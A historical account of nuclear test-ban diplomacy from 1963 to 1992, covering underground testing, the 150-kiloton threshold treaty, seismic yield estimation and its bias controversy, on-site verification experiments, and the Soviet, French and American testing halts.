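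The United States also had to explain leaks from its underground tests. In April 1966 the Pin Stripe test released a radioactive cloud through a crack in the ground. The cloud drifted towards the Midwest, and a herd of Nevada dairy cows had to stop grazing for a time. Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, sent a summary of the incident to a committee reviewing underground tests.

Both governments preferred to keep their complaints quiet. In December 1971 Holsey Handyside, a State Department official, told a British diplomat that there had been six Soviet leaks in the past year, and spoke of a "gentlemen's agreement" against publicising them. One of his reasons for pressing Moscow to improve containment was that airborne radioactivity fed opposition to all nuclear testing. The Soviet Union made no comparable effort to stop its leaks, which continued for years. The rule on debris was therefore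 in practice a loose standard that each side interpreted for itself, and neither wanted a dispute that might endanger underground testing.

### What the treaty closed off

The treaty ended tests of the largest weapons. The largest Soviet underground tests of the early 1970s were about 4 megatons, less than a tenth of the 1961 record. The United States lost little, because it wanted smaller warheads and could keep the large bombs it had already tested. The Soviet Union lost the chance to test its 100-megaton design at full yield.

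The loss of effects tests mattered more. Underground, the Pentagon could expose warheads, missile nose cones and complete satellites to radiation from a nuclear explosion. It could also set off a device on the floor of a large domed cavity to study how a surface explosion would damage missile silos and buried command posts. But underground tests could not reproduce a high-altitude explosion or its effects on radar and communications across a large area.

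Underground tests had evidently not given the Pentagon all the data it wanted on weapons effects. In 1972 it proposed to collect more from French atmospheric tests in the Pacific, under a programme called Nice Dog. The State Department objected that observing the tests so closely might amount to participation, which the treaty forbids, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, overruled it. The following year a White House committee approved a proposal by the Joint Chiefs to use helicopters to send radar signals through a mushroom cloud, to obtain data for missile defence.

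The treaty also hindered plans to use nuclear explosions in civil engineering. American planners had considered digging a second canal through Panama with about 250 nuclear explosions totalling 120 megatons, which would have required evacuating 16,000 square kilometres for months. After the Schooner excavation test in December 1968 spread radioactivity beyond the test site, the government approved no more excavation tests. The treaty was an obstacle to the canal because the fallout would have crossed borders, but cost and public opposition might have stopped the project anyway.

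### What continued underground

The weapons that mattered most to both sides after 1963 were small enough to test underground. The Nevada site could handle explosions of up to a megaton. The American Minuteman III missile, which entered service in 1970, carried three warheads of about 170 kilotons each. The Poseidon submarine missile, which followed in 1971, typically carried ten of about 40 kilotons. The key tests behind multiple-warhead missiles dated from before the 1958 halt, but designers still needed new tests to turn that work into particular warheads.

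Tunnel tests helped engineers harden warheads against the radiation from defensive explosions. Each improvement in missile defence gave designers a reason to harden their warheads, and harder warheads in turn required better defences.

In April 1973 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research and a former director of Livermore, argued against a complete ban. He wanted tests to develop new low-yield weapons, to help American forces survive an attack, to measure damage to targets and to check modified designs. He also feared that skilled scientists would lose interest without tests. Ten years after the treaty, the Pentagon still had a broad programme of work that it could do underground.

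### Cannikin

The Cannikin explosion of 6 November 1971 came close to the practical limit of underground testing. It tested the warhead for Spartan, an American interceptor missile designed to destroy incoming warheads above the atmosphere. Its official yield, "less than five megatons", is the largest of any American underground test.

The government took the Spartan test to Amchitka, an island in the Aleutians, because the shaking would have damaged too many buildings in Nevada. It had tried a remote valley in central Nevada in 1968, with an explosion of between 200 and 1,000 kilotons. In October 1969 it set off a one-megaton explosion, called Milrow, on Amchitka to check that the island could contain a larger one. Under the later depth rule, a five-megaton device would need a shaft about 6,800 feet deep.

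The Cannikin test strained relations with Canada. Opponents took their case to the US Supreme Court, which refused by four votes to three to stop the test. Cannikin showed that designers could test a weapon of several megatons without breaking the treaty, but only with years of preparation at a remote site. The Spartan system was in full operation for only a few months, in 1975 and 1976.

### The fall in fallout

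The clearest result of the treaty was the fall in atmospheric radioactivity. The United Nations committee on the effects of radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963, about 5% of the dose from natural sources. By 2000 it had fallen to about 0.005 millisieverts. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* adds that people downwind of test sites were exposed to less radiation immediately after tests, though underground testing did not eliminate this exposure.

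Any long pause in atmospheric testing would have reduced fallout, because debris in the upper atmosphere settles within a few years. The voluntary halt had been such a pause, but the tests of 1961 and 1962 undid its benefit. After 1963 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested in the atmosphere again. The treaty was a large part of the reason, although being able to test underground made it far easier for both countries to comply.

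### France and China

France and China, which the treaty did not bind, went on testing in the atmosphere. After China's first test, the United States urged it to sign the treaty, but China ignored the appeal. In June 1973, China tested a 2.4-megaton device in the atmosphere. Two months earlier, NASA had asked China through diplomatic channels to avoid high-altitude tests while astronauts were aboard the Skylab space station.

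France met stronger resistance because it tested in the Pacific, where Australia, New Zealand and several Latin American countries objected. In 1973 the International Court of Justice ruled against the French tests in a case brought by Australia and New Zealand, but France denied that the court had jurisdiction. Greenpeace also campaigned against the tests. France held its last atmospheric series in 1974.

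The United States put little pressure on France over its nuclear tests. From 1969 the Nixon administration avoided criticising them because it wanted better relations with France and had begun secretly helping the French nuclear programme. In 1973 the French defence minister asked for American help with underground testing. President Ford approved it in 1975, partly to discourage France from resuming atmospheric tests.

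China continued atmospheric testing for six more years. When American diplomats complained about fallout that reached the United States in 1976, a Chinese official replied that "the U.S. side has no credentials to raise this question". The United States had held more than 200 atmospheric tests of its own. After China's test of 16 October 1980, the last atmospheric test by any country, another official told the American embassy that China needed atmospheric tests until it could test underground, and could stop sooner with American help. China had held its first underground test in 1969, so he presumably meant that it could not yet do all its testing underground.

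International pressure clearly affected France, but both countries also stopped atmospheric testing when they had, or expected to have, another way to test. This suggests that the move underground spread partly because it hindered weapons programmes so little.

### The treaty's effect on the arms race

Critics see the treaty as a public-health measure that did little to limit the arms race. The National Security Archive argues that it even helped weapons development by making underground tests routine. Seaborg's regret over Kennedy's concessions to win the Joint Chiefs' support supports this view, since the first of their safeguards was a large underground test programme. In *National Security and the Nuclear-Test Ban* (1964), Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, Livermore's first director, argued that more weapons technology could no longer make either country safer, and that banning underground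 tests as well would not endanger the United States.

The critics also argue that by reducing fallout, the treaty removed the main reason the public had pressed for a complete ban. The timing is consistent with this, since no American government seriously tried to revive the complete ban until Jimmy Carter became president in 1977. Handyside's remark about leaks is more direct evidence, because it shows that officials knew how closely opposition to testing depended on radioactivity.

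But even in 1963, when fallout was at its worst, public pressure had not won a complete ban, and the Senate still lacked the votes for one. The military also remained strongly opposed. In March 1972 the Joint Chiefs defended underground testing in a memorandum that a White House aide called "highly charged" and "emotional", and Kissinger did not pass it on to Nixon. When the Soviet Union proposed a complete ban early in 1974, Nixon and Kissinger rejected it. The 1963 treaty probably made a complete ban easier to refuse, but it is doubtful that the treaty prevented one.

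According to the Nuclear Museum, the US State Department concedes that the 1963 test ban treaty had little practical effect on nuclear weapons development but regards it as an important precedent for later arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, followed in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union had at least shown that they could conclude an agreement and mostly keep it. It is hard to judge how much this contributed to later treaties, because the Cuban missile crisis had given both sides a strong reason to negotiate anyway.

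The evidence is weak for the historian Richard Rhodes's argument that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. In April 1964 an American intelligence committee concluded that neither geology nor cost would deter a new nuclear state from testing underground. In 1973 the State Department estimated that testing underground would add $15 million to $20 million to the cost of the French test programme, a modest sum for a country building a nuclear arsenal. India signed the treaty in 1963 and conducted its first nuclear test, which was underground, in May 1974.

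## Limits on the size of tests, 1974–1990

On 3 July 1974, less than seven weeks after India's test, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), which barred both countries from underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons after 31 March 1976. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty (PNET) of May 1976 applied the same limit to individual explosions for civil engineering. Neither treaty entered into force until December 1990, largely because Americans disagreed about whether seismic instruments could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

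### How the governments chose 150 kilotons

Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, describes the talks, in which he represented the Soviet Foreign Ministry. By the early 1970s, he writes, the United States and the Soviet Union had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads, including those for missiles that carried several, and had much less need for very large tests. Both also wanted an agreement that would strengthen détente, the easing of tension between them. Accepting the limit therefore required both sides to give up fairly little.

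The delegations wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left the yield limit blank. The Soviet ministries in charge of nuclear weapons had wanted a quota of roughly one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. A quota would have needed stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and a treaty that allowed megaton tests would have been hard to defend abroad. The Soviet delegation dropped the idea and left the limit to be decided at the summit.

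The account of how the limit was chosen is only second-hand. In 1984 William Hyland, a former aide to Henry Kissinger, told Timerbaev that the US military had wanted a limit of 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought this too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. At the summit Nixon proposed 150 instead, at Kissinger's urging. Brezhnev conferred with two colleagues outside the room and accepted, though Gromyko objected that the Americans had already agreed to 200. Timerbaev was not in the room but considered the story fairly reliable. If it is accurate, the number came from bargaining rather than from any technical boundary.

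A limit this high avoided the old problem of telling explosions from earthquakes. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976), a fact sheet issued on the day the limit took effect, states that both countries could tell the two apart at this yield with their own instruments. But they now had to measure an explosion's size, which is harder.

### The delay and the missing data

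The starting date of 31 March 1976 came almost 21 months after the signing. The delay left time to negotiate the treaty on civil explosions, but it also let both sides finish larger tests. According to the official American list, the United States set off several explosions of more than 200 kilotons in the first three months of 1976.

Neither country had ratified the treaty when the date arrived. Each announced separately that it would observe the limit anyway, according to the Federation of American Scientists. As in 1958, the two governments relied on parallel statements, but this time they had also signed a text that set a numerical limit.

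The treaty confined weapon tests to specified sites, and a protocol required each side to describe the geology of its sites to the other. Each side also had to give the yield, date, depth and position of two past explosions in every geologically distinct area, with yields of at least 15 kilotons and as close to 150 as possible. Seismologists could have calibrated their readings against these known yields. The two sides also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers cannot predict yields exactly.

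However, the governments were to exchange these data only when they exchanged instruments of ratification. President Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in July 1976. A week later the United States told the Soviet ambassador, in a note reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram 196181 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, that it could not predict how long ratification would take, and it took 14 years. Doubts about measuring Soviet tests held up ratification, which kept the United States from getting the data that would have improved the measurements. The data might not have ended the argument, though. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) notes that the treaty gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported, so many experts doubted the value of those figures.

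### Why civil explosions needed their own treaty

India called its test of May 1974 a peaceful nuclear explosion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not signed, accepted that such explosions might be useful and promised their benefits to states without nuclear weapons. Timerbaev points out that a device built for digging is not essentially different from a weapon. If the 150-kiloton limit had covered only weapon tests, the United States or the Soviet Union could have tested a larger weapon and described the test as a peaceful explosion.

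The United States had started its civil programme, Plowshare, first. It carried out 27 explosions with 35 devices between 1961 and 1973, the largest with a yield of 105 kilotons. The programme's director, Gerald Johnson, told Timerbaev that the Americans were soon disappointed, because the economic returns were small and the environmental risks were considerable.

The Soviet programme was much larger and still growing in 1974. It included 124 explosions, using 135 devices, between 1965 and 1988. (The Nuclear Weapon Archive's higher figure of 156 presumably includes tests that developed the devices.) Soviet planners wanted to increase the flow from oil and gas fields, create underground storage, bury industrial waste, stop runaway gas wells and study the Earth's deep structure. Most of the explosions were small, but some reached 80 to 140 kilotons. In 1971 engineers in the Perm region exploded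 three 15-kiloton charges together, throwing out soil, as an experiment in canal digging.

The Soviet Union insisted on a separate treaty so that this work could continue. The American programme was already winding down, so in practice the talks were about limiting Soviet explosions. They took 18 months, mainly because of the monitoring rules, compared with three weeks for the TTBT.

The PNET limits each individual explosion to 150 kilotons and a group of explosions to 1.5 megatons in total. Distant instruments might be unable to separate explosions set off almost together, so one explosion in a group could exceed the limit unnoticed. The treaty therefore lets the other side send observers to measure each explosion whenever the group's planned total exceeds 150 kilotons. Observers may also attend explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons if both sides agree that it would be useful. They may not see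 the device or seek information about its construction. According to the State Department, the treaty left the question of larger individual explosions for later, and the 1963 rule on radioactive debris crossing borders still applied.

The negotiators could not find a technical way to distinguish a civil explosion from a military one, so they went by location, counting any explosion at a weapons test site as a weapon test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. This closed the loophole in the size limit, but a government could still learn something about weapons from an explosion in a gas field. The rule also meant that explosions took place in areas where nobody had studied how the ground carried seismic waves. Seismologists are still studying these explosions, and Peacock (2026), in *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, used the announced yields of some of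 them to derive a new formula relating magnitude to yield.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of a distant explosion from its seismic magnitude, usually based on P-waves. The relation has the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* the yield in kilotons and log the logarithm to base 10. The number *b* gives the rise in magnitude when the yield increases tenfold. The number *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and it depends heavily on where the explosion takes place. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, quote these relations for explosions in hard rock at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, and for well-contained explosions below the water table in Nevada:

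Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

| Yield | Magnitude at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude in Nevada | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 4.45 | 3.92 | 0.53 |
| 10 kilotons | 5.20 | 4.73 | 0.47 |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 5.68 | 0.40 |

The difference comes from the rock deep below the two sites. Nevada lies in a geologically young region where the upper mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust, is unusually hot and may be partly molten. This part of the mantle absorbs much of the energy of P-waves on their way down. Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold and stable rock that transmits P-waves well. Distant instruments therefore record a stronger signal from a Soviet explosion than from an American one of the same yield.

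American analysts knew the exact yields of American tests and of some French ones, but of very few Soviet ones, so they built their formula on the tests they knew. If they applied it to a Soviet explosion and left a difference in magnitude *d* uncorrected, the estimated yield would be

*Y*(estimated) = *Y*(true) × 10^(*d*/*b*)

With *b* = 0.75 and *d* = 0.4, the multiplier is about 3.4, so a Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit appears to be about 510 kilotons. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a small error in magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield.

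| Uncorrected difference in magnitude | Apparent yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.1 | about 200 kilotons |
| 0.2 | about 280 kilotons |
| 0.4 | about 510 kilotons |

### The argument over the correction

The difference between the sites, usually called the bias, was known before the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987) report in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* that Defense Department studies had demonstrated it in the early 1970s, but that the government refused to accept them. In 1977 the government adopted a correction of 0.2, which they describe as a bureaucratic decision made against the evidence. If the true bias was 0.4, the correction removed only half of it, and a Soviet test at the limit still looked nearly twice as large as it was.

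Evernden had been one of the first to demonstrate the bias, so he was hardly neutral, but several kinds of measurement supported a larger correction. Long surface waves lose little energy because they travel above the hot part of the mantle. For 33 Soviet tests, the Nevada formula for P-waves gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did. P-waves also slow down in hot rock, and a comparison of their travel times gave a bias of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. The Office of Technology Assessment put the bias at about 0.3 to 0.4. It also reported that government panels of seismologists had repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and that the government had raised its figure several times in the previous decade.

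Estimates of the bias varied by site and method. For Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had held its largest tests, Evernden and Marsh preferred 0.35. In *Lg magnitudes and yield estimates for underground Novaya Zemlya nuclear explosions*, Nuttli (1988) used waves that travel through the crust and found a bias of only 0.20 there. He nevertheless estimated the largest test at that site since April 1976 at 145 kilotons, just under the limit.

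### Whether the Soviet Union exceeded the limit

The Reagan administration reported to Congress in March 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the TTBT. The accusation rested partly on the seismic magnitudes of the largest tests at Semipalatinsk, which reached about 6.2. In Nevada, that magnitude would have meant a yield of 600 to 700 kilotons. The accusation also rested on timing, because the largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk had been only about 5.8 when the limit took effect and rose about two years later. Some analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had first tested up to the 150-kiloton limit and then exceeded it.

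The Office of Technology Assessment found both arguments weak. With a bias of 0.35 and surface waves included, only a few tests still had estimated yields above 150 kilotons, and those estimates were within the scatter expected if the Soviet Union had kept to the limit. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues calculated an average yield of about 150 kilotons for the six largest explosions at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986. The later rise in magnitude had other possible explanations. A similar rise had occurred in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from Novaya Zemlya.

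About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Random error can explain both results, because it makes about half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons look slightly larger. Statistical studies at Livermore also concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

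The case for Soviet compliance was strong, though not perfect. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, went a little too far when he called the accusation "demonstrably false" in a 1988 paper on the FAS website. Even after correcting for a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated five large Soviet tests at 155 to 195 kilotons. They thought the correction might still be too small, or that the rock or the formula had affected the result, but they did not rule out slight breaches. An error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third, so seismic data could rule out Soviet tests of 500 kilotons much more easily than tests of 175.

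In contrast to the public accusation, the American and Soviet governments questioned each other fairly calmly in private about possible breaches. A Soviet count from 1985, kept by Timerbaev, lists 13 American inquiries since 1976 and 8 Soviet ones since 1978. None led to a formal claim.

### Random error and systematic error

American officials often described their estimates of Soviet yields as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate. Critics of the treaty took this to mean that the Soviet Union could safely test at 300 kilotons.

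The Office of Technology Assessment explained that a cheating state can't rely on random error to hide a test above the limit, because it can't know in advance whether the error will make the test look smaller or larger. Suppose the state tests at 200 kilotons and the other side's estimates have a random uncertainty of a factor of two. One test has about a 21% chance of appearing to be below 150 kilotons, but the chance that five such tests all do so is less than 1 in 2,000. A state that knows about a systematic error, such as the site bias, may be able to exploit it, because the error affects every test in the same direction.

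Analysts could reduce random error in yield estimates by combining independent measurements. Three methods, each accurate to a factor of two, are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5. In Nevada, combining three kinds of seismic measurement reduced the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3. Most seismologists thought the same approach would give a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 at the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. To do better, they needed to calibrate the site with explosions of known yield.

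### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole, typically about ten metres from the device for a test near 150 kilotons. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up and short-circuits it. Equipment on the surface records how quickly the undamaged length shrinks. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so analysts can calculate the yield if they know the properties of the rock.

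In 1986 the administration proposed using CORRTEX at the test site, and later sought to use it for every test above 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that CORRTEX measurements were uncertain by a factor of 1.3, the same as seismic measurements at a calibrated site. CORRTEX also required foreign staff at each test, and it could not detect a secret test elsewhere. The office therefore considered it most useful for calibration, since a few on-site measurements would make the seismic estimates of all later tests more accurate. Those measurements would also let seismologists re-examine their estimates of earlier tests, so the Soviet offer of July 1987 to accept them was hard to reconcile with a long record of cheating.

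Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They agreed on two nuclear explosions, one at each country's test site, with both sides measuring the yield on site. Teams from each country visited the other's site in January 1988 to prepare. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August. The White House said that day that the purpose was to make it easier to agree on effective verification of the TTBT (Reagan Library, 1988). The second followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

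According to the Reagan Library, the White House announced on the day of the second explosion that the experiment had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive. Nobody could have fully analysed the Soviet explosion by then, so this was more a negotiating position than a scientific result. A later seismic study estimated the yield of that explosion at about 112 kilotons. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the experiment, claimed in a 2005 interview that the American explosion had reached 180 kilotons, well over the agreed maximum of 150. Timerbaev repeats this figure and adds that the Americans were very upset and asked the Soviet side not to discuss it publicly. The official American list gives the yield of the American explosion as 100 to 150 kilotons.

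The experiment mattered most because it let each side measure the yield of an explosion at the other's site. It also showed that foreign technicians could work beside a nuclear device without learning how it was built. But one explosion at each site could not represent every type of rock there. Later work has supported treating Semipalatinsk separately. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) presents a formula for the site that closely fits yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

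### The protocols of 1990

On 1 June 1990 the two governments signed new monitoring protocols to replace the originals. Each side could measure the other's tests with cables near the device if the planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons, and could use seismic stations inside the other country. For tests above 35 kilotons it could send inspectors to examine the site and take rock samples. The PNET's new protocol had similar rules. Both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990.

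By then the Soviet Union had already held its last test, on 24 October, so the rules never applied to a Soviet explosion. They did set a lasting precedent, because the Soviet Union had accepted foreign measurements at its most secret sites, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later included some of the methods.

### What the limit did to warheads

According to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the Ford administration claimed that the TTBT removed the possibility of testing weapons "beyond the fractional-megaton range". This was true, but both countries could still build and deploy larger weapons. Designers could test such a weapon only at reduced yield. They had to infer its full yield, and how confident they could be of reaching it, from these tests and from computer codes they had checked against larger explosions before 1976.

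Several American warheads above the limit entered service after it began. The yields below are published estimates.

| Warhead | Delivered by | Yield | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|
| W78 | Minuteman III missile | About 335 kilotons | 1979 |
| B83 | Aircraft | About 1.2 megatons | 1983 |
| W87 | Peacekeeper missile | About 300 kilotons | 1986 |
| W88 | Trident II submarine missile | About 475 kilotons | 1990 |

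Work on the W78 began before March 1976, so its designers may have used data from some larger tests. The B83 is the clearest case, because it entered service seven years after the limit took effect and its yield was about eight times the limit. The Soviet Union also kept deploying missile warheads that Western analysts put at 500 kilotons or more.

Full-yield tests would presumably have given designers more confidence in these weapons, and the limit may have discouraged some unusual designs. But the armed forces judged the remaining uncertainty acceptable, at least for designs close to ones that had already worked. The American record of large tests made that uncertainty much easier to accept, and the treaty bound only the two states with the most experience.

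Both countries were also moving towards smaller and more accurate warheads for reasons of their own. The American W76 submarine warhead, which entered service in 1978, had a yield of about 100 kilotons. The general decline in yields is therefore hard to credit to the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the test treaties had neither reduced the number of tests nor prevented new types of warheads.

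### Proposals for a much lower limit

In the 1980s, members of Congress who wanted to restrain new weapons turned to limits between 1 and 10 kilotons, all below the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In August 1986, during a Soviet testing halt, the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money in 1987 for tests above 1 kiloton. The cut would apply only if the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted American monitoring.

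The proposed limits were all far stricter than the TTBT's. A limit of 10 kilotons would have ended useful tests of most complete thermonuclear weapons, even at reduced yield. Designers could still have tested many fission primaries at or near full strength and then, at some risk, combined a new primary with a proven secondary. A limit of 1 kiloton would also have stopped most full tests of modern primaries. It would still have allowed safety experiments and some research, but a laboratory would have found it much harder to certify a new strategic warhead.

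Lower limits were also harder to monitor. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1988 that the United States could monitor a 10-kiloton limit with high confidence, even against a state trying to hide its tests, although it would want seismic stations inside the Soviet Union to measure yields accurately. Below 10 kilotons, a state might weaken the seismic signal by setting off the explosion in an underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Most experts thought that stations throughout the country, together with restrictions on cavities and large industrial blasts, could support a limit of about 5 kilotons. Estimates of the lowest workable limit ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. The office found no convincing evidence that seismologists could reliably identify decoupled tests below 1 or 2 kilotons.

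The choice of limit also affected how much a small breach would matter. Designers would have learned little more from a test at 170 kilotons than from one at 150. With a lower limit, they might have learned something important about a new design from a test only slightly above it. The office warned against setting a limit where a small excess could matter this much, which weakened the case for simply choosing the lowest yield that instruments could measure.

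The paper suggested starting with a limit of 10 kilotons while building a monitoring network designed for a limit of 1 or 2. Both countries could then lower the limit as they learned how well the network worked. This would have settled many of the technical disputes with evidence, but it would also have allowed the laboratories to keep testing primaries in the meantime.

The Reagan administration opposed further limits because it held that the United States would need some testing for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence. The House dropped its amendment shortly before Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in October 1986. In return, the administration agreed to ask the Senate again to approve the TTBT and the PNET. The House passed a similar 1-kiloton amendment by 234 votes to 187 in May 1987, but it did not become law.

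## From national halts to a complete ban, 1985–1996

The Soviet Union began a nuclear testing halt in August 1985, five months after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The US House of Representatives hoped to match it in 1986, but no other nuclear state joined. Moscow, Paris and Washington later each stopped testing by a separate national decision, and domestic politics played a large part in all three. In 1996, Russia, the United States, Britain, France and China all signed a treaty banning every nuclear explosion.

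### A halt that nobody joined

*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes Gorbachev's halt as partly a bid for public support during the dispute over medium-range missiles in Europe. The halt was also a response to pressure from non-aligned governments and from groups such as the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Johnson ran Greenpeace's test-ban campaign from 1988 to 1992, so her account of what campaigners achieved should be read with some caution. She also reported on the later treaty talks from beginning to end.

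The Reagan administration opposed any further limits and continued testing. When Gorbachev extended the halt in 1986, Reagan shifted the discussion from stopping tests to measuring them by inviting Soviet experts to Nevada to watch a demonstration of CORRTEX, which measures a test's yield with a cable.

Gorbachev was under pressure from his own military and had gained little from the halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after the first American test of the year. The Arms Control Association counts 27 Soviet tests in 1984, none in 1986 and 23 in 1987. The Soviet Union did not rush to test as it had in 1961, so its designers seem to have lost about a year and a half of testing without making it up.

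There was also one false alarm during the halt. On 1 August 1986, instruments recorded a tremor near the test site on Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Smith reported in *Geosciences* that recordings from the surrounding region were not enough to identify its cause, but data from more distant stations showed that it was an earthquake.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. In 1963 Soviet negotiators had refused even to discuss how an inspection would work. Cochran (1987) recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the NRDC had a month to start and raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station opened at Karkaralinsk on 9 July, and by the end of August three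 were operating about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk site. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a leading Soviet scientist told reporters that the aim was to convince sceptics that instruments inside the country could verify a ban.

The stations could help settle the argument over Soviet yields. A P-wave loses the same amount of energy in either direction between Nevada and Kazakhstan, and the American government knew the yields of its own tests. Recordings of those tests in Kazakhstan therefore gave a direct measure of the loss, which analysts could use to correct their estimates of Soviet yields. The early results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

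They were also relevant to whether a much lower limit was possible. According to one calculation that Cochran cites, 40 stations of this type, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could monitor a 1-kiloton limit even if a cheater muffled explosions in large cavities. The calculation assumed quiet sites and rock that carries high-frequency waves well, and the first Kazakh data supported both assumptions. According to Johnson, the project's experiments with chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons showed that nearby stations could detect a muffled 1-kiloton test. The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious in 1988 about muffled tests this small. Monitoring a known test site with three nearby stations was also much easier than monitoring the whole Soviet Union with a network.

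Both governments restricted the work. After Soviet testing resumed, an official flew in before each test to seal the instruments, and delays in restarting them kept the stations shut about half the time. Cochran answered that the project was meant to catch unannounced tests, and that the Soviet Union was now giving a private group advance notice of its announced ones. The US administration would let the Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations only if they first attended a CORRTEX demonstration. Otherwise they could stay for only seven days.

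Johnson reports that the project helped Gorbachev win support at home for extending the halt but had little immediate effect in Washington. It did weaken the claim that nobody could verify a ban. The American weapons laboratories began to rely more on the argument that warheads would become unsafe or unreliable without tests.

### Kazakhstan and the last Soviet test

In February 1989 two underground tests at Semipalatinsk leaked more radioactivity than expected. Olzhas Suleimenov, a popular Kazakh poet, condemned the tests on television and asked viewers to march to the centre of Almaty, then the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan. Tens of thousands did, and they called their movement Nevada–Semipalatinsk to link it with protesters at the American site. The movement drew on Kazakh nationalism as well as fear of radiation. Soviet tests had leaked for years without a similar response, so the new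 freedom to protest probably mattered as much as the leaks.

Many people credit the movement with forcing Moscow to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989. Moscow later announced that it would close Semipalatinsk by 1993, which left only the less convenient site on Novaya Zemlya. In October 1990 four Greenpeace campaigners landed there, measured high radiation at old test shafts and were arrested. The last Soviet test followed on 24 October, although Johnson dates it to the 18th. Gorbachev declared a second halt a year later, shortly before the Soviet Union broke up. A leaked memorandum from February 1992 showed that Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, was willing to resume testing, but he extended the halt after campaigners publicised the memorandum.

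### The French halt and the American law of 1992

President François Mitterrand suspended French testing on 8 April 1992. His Socialist Party had just done badly in regional elections, while the Greens, who wanted a test ban, had won almost 15% of the vote. Johnson suspects Mitterrand expected the United States and Britain to keep testing, which would have let France take credit for restraint and resume later.

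In Washington, Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached a nine-month halt to testing to an energy and water spending bill. Senator Bennett Johnston argued against it in the Congressional Record for 3 August 1992. He pointed out that all but one of the four or five tests planned for that year concerned safety. Most American warheads, he said, still lacked available protections such as an explosive that is nearly impossible to set off by accident. He added a list of 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons. None had caused even a partial nuclear explosion, so the list was also evidence that existing weapons withstood accidents well.

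The final law met this objection by allowing some safety tests under strict conditions. *Public Law 102-377* (U.S. Congress, 1992) barred U.S. tests before 1 July 1993, then allowed up to 15 by the end of September 1996, with no more than five in any reporting period. Each period could include one reliability test and one British test. The rest had to be tests of weapons fitted with modern safety features, under a plan for adding such features to the stockpile. To hold safety tests, the government therefore also had to plan to pay for safer warheads.

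The law banned all testing after 30 September 1996 unless another state tested after that date. The version that Hatfield introduced in August did not include this exception, and Johnson attributes its addition to lobbying by the Bush administration. The law also required the president to produce a plan for a multilateral ban by the same date, which became the deadline for the treaty.

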